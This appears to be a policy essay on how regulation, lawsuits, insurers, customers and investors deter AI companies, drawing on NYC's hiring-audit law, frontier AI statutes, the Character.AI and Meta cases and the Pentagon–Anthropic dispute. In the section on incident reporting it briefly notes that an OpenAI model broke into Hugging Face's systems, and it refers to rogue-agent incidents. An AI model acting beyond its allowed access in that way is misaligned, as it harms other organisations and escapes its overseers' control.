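Criminologists know much less about deterring companies than about deterring burglars. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) explain in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* that the United States has no national database of corporate crime, that most studies describe a single sensational case, and that the agencies that fund criminology prefer research on street crime.

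*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is the main attempt to combine the available evidence. It sorts 80 results from 58 studies into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Neither laws nor punishments alone had a statistically significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies did, although not in every type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

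Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections that include some education or cooperation, backed by other measures. They compare this to "responsive regulation", an approach associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with advice and moves to heavier penalties if a company does not respond. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called their review diligent but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests. The research organisation 3ie, in its map of evidence on the rule of law, gives the review a low confidence rating. The review also covers offences as different as price-fixing and pollution, so its null result for punishments doesn't show that fines never work. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* similarly found that combined measures worked better than single ones, but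 it looked at public officials, who face different temptations from companies.

Workplace safety offers better evidence, partly because injuries are easy to count. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often. Because the inspections were random, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a study of companies that regulators had chosen to inspect because they were dangerous.

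*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. Results varied so widely between studies that this average is a poor guide to any particular programme. The two most recent studies showed a reduction of about 11%, close to the Californian figure.

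Penalties seem to improve workplace safety when they follow an inspection. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) reports strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or fine reduce injuries, and that the chance of an inspection alone is less effective. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not. But in one American study they reviewed, lower death rates were associated with inspections and advisory visits, not with higher average penalties.

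A distant threat works less well than a visit, which fits poorly with the deterrence formula, since the threat is supposed to change behaviour before anyone pays a fine. Managers may underestimate *p* until an inspector arrives. The visit may also work because the inspector tells them what is wrong, which in COM-B terms adds capability as well as motivation. This may also be why punishments look weak by themselves in one body of research but useful in the other, where they follow an inspection.

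In one study covered by Schubert and colleagues' review, repeated violations became less common after inspections at companies with at least 250 employees, but more common at those with up to 20. This is mildly encouraging for regulating frontier developers, but less so for regulating small deployers. In another study in the review, companies that had broken the rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. A developer that sells the same model everywhere would find it harder to shift violations in this way than a manufacturer with several factories, but a deployer could stop using a tool in one city and keep using it elsewhere.

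AI testing is harder to inspect than workplace safety. An inspector can spot an unguarded saw in minutes, but judging whether a developer has tested a model properly requires specialists, access to the model and some agreement on what counts as proper testing. Without these, inspectors may end up checking only paperwork.

### Why rules can produce paperwork

Symbolic compliance, or paperwork without the practice behind it, can develop without anyone being cynical. A regulator with a small staff asks for something it can check, such as a policy or an audit report. The company gives the job to its lawyers, who produce what the rule describes. The engineers may never hear about the rule, or may only be told to fill in another form. If the regulator then treats the document as proof of good practice, nobody has much reason to check what the engineers do.

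A vague rule makes this easier because a company can choose the interpretation that costs it least. A rule that attaches no consequences to what a company reports also makes it easier, since the company can disclose a poor result, or a good result on a question that hardly matters, and carry on as before. Deng and colleagues therefore urge policymakers to favour rules that companies can put into practice and that hold them to account for substance instead of procedure.

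Paperwork is sometimes useful, because researchers can examine a published audit, and a company that has to measure a problem may discover that it has one. Whether this happens depends on the details of the rule. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented AI example.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or filters candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how people of different sexes and races fare, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not ban tools that produce unequal results, but its backers expected publicity to help job seekers avoid biased employers and give those employers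 a reason to buy fairer software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. Eighteen employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it mainly represents employers of professionals.

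These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One interviews whoever ranks highest, and the other tells its recruiters to give the ranking the same weight as a candidate's experience. The law covers only the first employer. An outsider can't see how much weight recruiters give the ranking, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

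Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean that an employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt, or uses no such software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It changed where it used the tools but did not make them fairer, much as some companies moved their safety violations to other states.

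### Why an employer might hide a completed audit

Publishing an audit can cost an employer much more than conducting one. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that tells them to look for discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8, which just meets the threshold. An employer that publishes a lower ratio gives people evidence they could use to sue it.

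Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation lasting a full year could cost an employer at most $547,500. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, an employer that cares only about money would conduct and publish it if the chance of being fined that maximum were above about 4%. If publishing a bad result also added a hypothetical $200,000 in expected legal costs, the chance would have to be above about 40%. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the most reason not to publish an audit.

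The published audits fit this account. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit showing ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' accounts are second-hand, but the employers who published are clearly not a random sample.

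For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software falls outside the law.

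Some of the published audits also revealed little. Auditors left out the many applicants who had not stated their sex or race. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, if another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. For tools that give scores, the law requires only the share of each group that scored above the median, so an employer that interviews the top 5% can publish an audit without reporting what share of each group reached the top 5%. Some employers or auditors later posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which made changes harder to follow.

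This is symbolic compliance in the strict sense, since an employer could meet the law's requirements and learn very little about its own hiring. The missing audits are a different failure, because employers that publish nothing do not show even symbolic compliance. Neither study can show whether the law reduced discrimination, because employers had no duty to publish results before it took effect and only a few have done so since.

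### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. This was unlikely to work, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much the score counted. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

After an audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.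 Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Some of the 17 may not be violations, but if staff miss most problems in the documents they review, *p* is very low for employers they never examine. Raising the maximum fine would have done little about this, because the regulator itself lacked capability. Its staff needed training and a better procedure.

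The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff, routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* described an agency with a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had earlier run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The article lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. WilmerHale and DLA Piper sell compliance advice, so both law firms have a reason to make enforcement sound imminent. Searching the same 391 employers again would show whether the threat of enforcement has changed anything, though more audits might also mean that more employers had bought the software.

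The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers might then worry less about having a bad ratio or publishing it, although private lawsuits would remain possible. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could provide some of the evidence that the audits did not.

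### Laws on frontier developers

The new state laws define the companies they cover mainly by measurable features, such as annual revenue and the computing power used in training. A large developer therefore can't easily exempt itself by describing its internal decisions differently, as companies can under Local Law 144. The EU also uses computing power to identify the models that face its strictest rules.

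Zhu explains that California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

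| Law | In force from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and justify material changes to it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
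| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; under the Code, reassess the framework at least every 12 months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to promise less or to use phrases such as "may consider", which are almost impossible to violate. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

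The EU's fines can be much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's revenue continued at its second-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $800 million. With a 50% chance of being caught, that would justify spending up to $400 million on compliance, compared with $500,000 for a first violation in New York. These figures assume the maximum fines, and a regulator that expects years of litigation may settle for far less. But a $10 million round of tests that would be irrational under the New York fine alone could pay for itself under the European one, even with a 2% chance of being caught.

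The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which makes the EU's system the closest of the four to the workplace inspections that reduced injuries. The similarity in practice depends on how often the AI Office uses these powers and whether its staff understand what they see. The Illinois audits could serve a similar purpose, since an auditor inside the company may notice a skipped test that nobody outside would. But Local Law 144 also required independent auditors, and they mostly calculated the ratios that the rules specified. Auditors will find much more if they check whether engineers followed a framework than if they only check whether it exists.

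Regulators may have trouble detecting incidents that developers don't report. If a model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim may report it. But if a model misbehaves only on its developer's computers, no one outside the company sees it, so a regulator may learn of it only if the developer or one of its staff discloses it. New York's 72-hour deadline gives a company less time than California's 15 days to find reasons not to report, but the first reports will probably be less complete.

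### What developers have changed so far

The frontier laws have most clearly affected the documents that companies publish. In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In it, the company commits to listing and justifying its changes within 30 days of any material update. Zhu notes that this repeats the statute's requirement almost word for word, adding only the list. Competition or conscience might have led Anthropic to publish something, but neither explains why its deadline matches the statute's.

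Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework, without telling readers of the policy where they had gone. Zhu counted this among the weakenings, removals and relocations. The move may have made the commitments stronger in one respect, because a company that breaks a promise in its legally required framework can face a fine. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the framework from its website, so outsiders can read the framework's list of changes but cannot check it.

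xAI revised its framework in the same month. By Zhu's count it added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one, whereas its previous revision, in August 2025, had weakened, removed or moved 17 and strengthened only 10. The timing suggests that the Californian deadline had something to do with the improvement. It did not last. In June 2026, with SB 53 in force, xAI weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10.

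Companies also did not become more open about their revisions. Their public accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes before January 2026 and 67% afterwards. Zhu had only three revisions from before that date and five from after it, which is too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign of improvement. The lack of improvement is partly due to the wording of the rules. Under SB 53, a company must justify a revision, but it can do that in a paragraph about its general approach without listing what it dropped. The EU's Code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a few broad statements can satisfy this too.

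Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since the people who revise a framework know what they changed, and the list would be easy to check against the old and new versions. In Europe, regulators could start without a new law, because the AI Office already receives every update from companies that have signed the Code and could compare the versions itself.

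Companies may not be following even the existing rule. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. This does not establish a breach of SB 53, because the statute does not define "material modification" and Zhu was counting changes to individual commitments, not applying the law. Settling the matter would require an enquiry by the attorney general, and other developers will take the duty more seriously if cases like this lead to enquiries.

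Legal requirements don't explain why safety frameworks exist. Twelve companies published theirs after the voluntary commitments made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and several did so long before any statute required it. Some may have expected legislation and wanted to be ready, as some companies in Deng and colleagues' review did. Deng and colleagues suggest that governments encourage such preparation by signalling early what they intend to require. Imitation and pressure from governments probably played a part too, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate these influences.

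There is even less reason to credit the laws for the 2026 training pauses, which followed the incidents with rogue agents. SB 53 may have given OpenAI an extra reason to follow its framework, because ignoring a published rule had become a legal risk. But fear of a $1 million fine hardly explains why the company went further than the framework required.

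## Lawsuits, insurers, customers and investors

A careless company can be fined, but people it has harmed can also sue, insurers can raise its premiums, customers can leave and investors can sell. These groups can act without a new AI law, but they all depend on information that AI companies often keep to themselves.

| Who applies the pressure | What they need to know | Where it tends to break down |
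|---|---|---|
| Injured people, and states that sue for their residents | What caused the harm and, usually, whether the company was careless | Nobody can trace the harm, or it exceeds what the company can pay |
| Insurers | How likely a loss is, and which precautions make it less likely | There are few past losses to learn from, and many customers could claim at once |
| Customers | How safe a product is compared with its rivals | They care mainly about harm to themselves, and some want fewer limits |
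| Investors | How much a risk could cost the company | Harm to outsiders may never cost the company anything |

### How damages return the cost of harm

Damages are money that a court orders a company to pay to people it has harmed. They raise *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears. If *s* were always 1, a company that considered only its own finances would take every precaution that prevented more expected harm than it cost. The company would have a reason to find those precautions itself, so a regulator would not have to identify them.

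But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and more testing would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the testing would be worth up to $500 million to society. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and it would pay at most $50 million for the testing. In this example, *s* can't rise above 0.1, however strict the court is. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that companies in this position tend to take too little care.

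The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A staged release that limited the harm to $20 billion would reduce society's expected losses by $800 million, but the disaster would still bankrupt the company.

The other difficulty is tracing the harm to the company. If a criminal plans an attack with the help of a chatbot and several textbooks, the victims may never learn that he used the chatbot, and a court would struggle to decide how much difference it made. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm. In theory a court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by five, but for a harm of $4 billion that would come to $20 billion, more than a company worth $10 billion could pay.

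### What Character.AI changed after families sued

Harm from chatbots is easier to trace than most AI harms because the company usually stores the conversations. Character.AI offers chatbots, often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its service was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families then accused it of showing their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed to settle five of the cases in early 2026, including Garcia's. As a result, no jury in those cases decided when a chatbot company is liable for a death.

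After the first lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In late 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have conversations with its chatbots, which was the service's main feature, and limited them to creating one-time stories or videos. The lawsuits probably contributed to the restriction, but senators were also investigating the company's safety practices, and state attorneys general wanted it to check users' ages.

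Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs alone would probably have bankrupted the company. It spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can bring down an AI company.

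Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for victims. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney bid another $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the platform bid at $24.7 million. Together, the two bids would cover about six months of the company's losses. People with unpaid injury claims are generally paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

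Some of the people who built Character.AI had already been paid when Garcia sued. Two months earlier, in August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology, bought out its investors and brought its founders back to Google. The families also sued Google, which had money and joined the settlement, but victims of another start-up might have no such defendant to sue.

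Bankruptcy can also put safety changes at risk, because a new owner may not want to keep them. In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale of Character.AI. A draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*), although the court could still add them to its order. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards.

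### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta had far more money to pay its claimants. In August 2026 it agreed to settle claims, brought by nearly every American state, that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and misled the public about the risks. The case concerned social media, not AI chatbots, so it is indirect evidence about AI firms.

Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large social media companies adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The yearly payments would average only about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. Florida's attorney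 general refused to join the settlement and called the payouts "peanuts".

The changes to the products may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. Only a parent can lift the limit or the block. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This could make the auditor more useful than the ones AI companies agreed to hire under the White House accord. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

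Meta also tied some terms to what its rivals do. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta owes the extra money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay the same amount, according to Newsday (2026). Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face a limit on one app simply move to another. This is the problem of a firm that would be careful if its rivals were too. The settlement gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals, but it also lets Meta cite the public interest to justify doing less until the rivals agree.

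Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objected that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". A two-hour limit does not change what children see during those two hours. Meta still faces lawsuits from individuals and school districts, and The Information's *Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* cites lawyers who said the settlement was unlikely to help the company with its other cases.

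The process took about five years. Newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, 29 states sued in 2023, and the settlement came in 2026. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, so damages would probably arrive too late to change the model that caused the harm. To prevent the harm, the fear of damages would have to influence the developer before it occurred.

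### When insurance reduces harm

An insurer can bring some of that future cost forward. Suppose a company that uses AI wants $50 million of cover, and the insurer thinks it has a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected claim is $1 million a year, so the insurer might charge $1.3 million to cover that plus its own costs and profit. If better testing halved the chance of a claim, the premium could fall to $650,000. The saving would show up in next year's budget, where it would be visible even to a manager who would dismiss a disaster that may never happen.

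Insurers can also set conditions, such as requiring that a system be tested, or exclude some losses altogether. But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay if things go wrong. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Whether insurance reduces harm depends largely on whether the insurer can observe the customer's precautions and set premiums accordingly.

Studies of other risks have found that insurance can either reduce harm or increase it. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines underground fuel tanks in the United States. When Michigan closed a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. The paper estimates that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks. *The Effect of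 Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) finds that traffic deaths rose as American states made more drivers buy insurance. The results may differ because insurers can easily find out a tank's age but can't watch how carefully someone drives.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and the evidence that it improves security is disappointing. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that it encourages companies to strengthen their defences, because insurers offer lower premiums to well-protected customers and turn away badly protected ones. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) studied the British market in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* and concluded that insurers had so far struggled to improve their customers' security. Tomei and colleagues also describe owners of commercial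 buildings who responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs, which prevent damage. Some of those owners also accepted higher deductibles, which only made them pay more of any loss themselves.

Some insurers have been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers see AI as a new market. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The assessment lets the insurer examine the product before setting a price.

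A company whose insurance excludes AI losses has to bear them itself, which may make it more careful. But if it can't afford those losses, its victims get less than they would have if it had been insured.

Tomei and colleagues explain that AI is difficult to insure because insurers can't easily see why a model fails, courts have not settled who is liable, and thousands of companies may build on the same model. The last problem is probably the most serious. Insurers can pay for one warehouse fire because thousands of other warehouses don't burn down that year, but a fault in a popular model could produce claims from all its users in the same week. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds might help. Investors who buy these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, which spreads the cost well beyond the insurance industry.

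Compulsory insurance could in principle remove the limit set by a company's assets. If the $10 billion company in the earlier example had to insure against the full $100 billion, it would pay at least $1 billion for cover when the chance of disaster was 1%. Halving that chance would save it about $500 million, which is what the extra testing was worth to society. But no insurer is likely to offer that much cover to one AI company, and nobody could confidently say that the chance was 1% rather than 0.1%.

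The American nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance for its own site, and since 1975 all operators have had to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that insurance covers. This makes more than $16 billion available and gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. But the law also deliberately caps the industry's total liability, which keeps *s* below 1 for the worst accidents.

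### What customers ask for

Before signing a contract, a business that buys an AI system may be able to insist on precautions such as test results, the right to inspect the supplier, or a promise to report faults. Large customers have the most leverage, and developers already listen to them, as the IBM interviews showed. Tomei and colleagues note that some suppliers have offered their customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses if a claim arises from the product. An indemnity moves the cost of a claim to the company that built the model, which is often best able to fix the model. Even if the indemnity is unlimited, that company can pay only as much as it owns.

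Trust is a weaker signal when customers can't judge what they are buying. A hospital can check whether a system misreads scans, but not whether the developer protects its models from theft. The hospital also has little commercial reason to ask, since a theft would mostly harm other people. Customers are therefore more likely to press for reliability and privacy than for precautions against catastrophic misuse.

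Governments differ from other customers because they can use their spending to pursue public goals. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard with similar cities that did not. In the cities with the requirement, private developers also adopted the standard more often, and more local suppliers trained in how to meet it. This comparison is better evidence than a supplier's claim that its customers value safety. But compliance with a building standard is much easier to check than the safety of a frontier model, and a government may use its spending to seek something other than more safety.

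### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following week Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

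The department's objection to the limits extended beyond these two uses. A military buyer needs to know that a system will work when it is needed, and a supplier that disapproves of an operation might change the model. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic argued that its products could enable mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and that it should not have to sell them for those purposes.

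The courts have disagreed about the government's response, which was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings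 in three major cases since 2018.

The pressure did not make Anthropic drop its limits. The contract was small for Anthropic, which by the second quarter of 2026 was taking in $200 million in less than two days. The designation could cost it much more, because contractors also can't use Claude for Pentagon work. It may also influence other developers. A company that depends more on government work now has a reason to avoid limits that the Pentagon might reject, and outsiders would never know which limits it had left out.

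### What share prices and shareholder votes reveal

Investors can make money scarcer for a company they consider dangerous. Tomei and colleagues describe their calculation with a simple formula:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

*RAV* is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, *E*(*X*) its expected return, *σ*(*X*) how widely the return could vary, and *λ* how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a developer can release a well-tested model with an expected profit of $100 million and a standard deviation of $40 million, or a poorly tested one with an expected profit of $110 million and a standard deviation of $120 million. With *λ* at 0.5, the well-tested model is worth $80 million to the investor and the poorly tested one $50 million. With *λ* at 0.1, they are worth $96 million and $98 million, so the investor prefers the poorly tested model. Tomei and colleagues argue that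 *λ* falls when investors are excited about a technology, which is when many new models are likely to appear.

Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce an investor's return from a company unless somebody makes the company pay for it. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy may consider that harm anyway, since a disaster caused by one company could damage the fund's other investments. This gives large funds a reason to want safer AI, but it is not evidence that they have acted on it.

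Researchers can measure investors' reactions to news with an event study, which compares a share's price change after the news with the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises by 0.5%, the share's expected rise is 0.6%. If the share rises by 1%, researchers would attribute the remaining 0.4 percentage points to the news.

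Studies of other industries have measured how investors react to accidents. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries and found that the companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value within two days. They lost more when people died or toxic chemicals escaped. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that share prices fell about 0.6% on the day a leak of personal data was announced, but the effect soon faded. Investors notice accidents, but falls of this size give a company little reason to delay a profitable product.

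For AI, the evidence is mostly single cases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advert for its Bard chatbot included a factual error about a telescope. But Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before, and investors may have worried more that Google was falling behind than that its chatbot was unreliable, in which case the loss would encourage companies to speed up.

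Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day it announced its settlement. Share prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, and investors had known about the lawsuit for years, so they may have been relieved that the outcome was not worse rather than pleased with the payment. One day's movement, without an adjustment for the rest of the market, isn't enough to tell which.

Shareholders can also propose resolutions, although most of these are only advisory in the United States. In 2024, a resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote. It failed, but that is a lot of support for a proposal that management opposed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot win a vote without him. Investors in a private company have even fewer public ways to object, although a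 large investor may have a seat on the board.

Publicly traded companies also have to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if a company hides them. This gives company lawyers a reason to mention AI risk but little reason to describe it precisely. Saeri and colleagues found that many of the largest companies had not mentioned it at all.

### The case for governing AI through markets

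Tomei and colleagues think that insurers, auditors, customers and investors could together do much of what people expect from regulators, though they don't claim that markets alone would protect the public. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to keep learning about that risk. Many businesses also hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure what might go wrong, so reliable safety information could increase sales. Tomei and colleagues think the main thing missing is a standard set of disclosures, covering matters such as adversarial testing and how a model should behave. Insurers could then price products on the same basis, and customers could compare them.

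The argument for disclosure is strongest for risks that fall on the buyer. A bank that knows how often a model makes mistakes can demand a better one, and its supplier will want to provide it. Disclosure would do much less about a model that works perfectly for the bank but also helps somebody build a weapon. It would help there only if courts or regulators then made the developer pay, or if enough customers cared about harm to other people.

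Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often have neither the ability nor the incentive to make their customers safer. One reason is that safety research is expensive and easy to copy. An insurer that spends millions to learn which tests prevent AI accidents will soon have to put those tests in its policies, where competitors can read them.

Markets may also need regulation to work. If disclosure is voluntary, companies can withhold bad results, as many New York employers seem to have done with their audits. Michigan's tank owners bought private insurance partly because federal rules required them to prove they could pay for a leak, and the insurers decided which tanks were dangerous. Without the rules, some owners would probably have bought no insurance and left the state to clean up their leaks.

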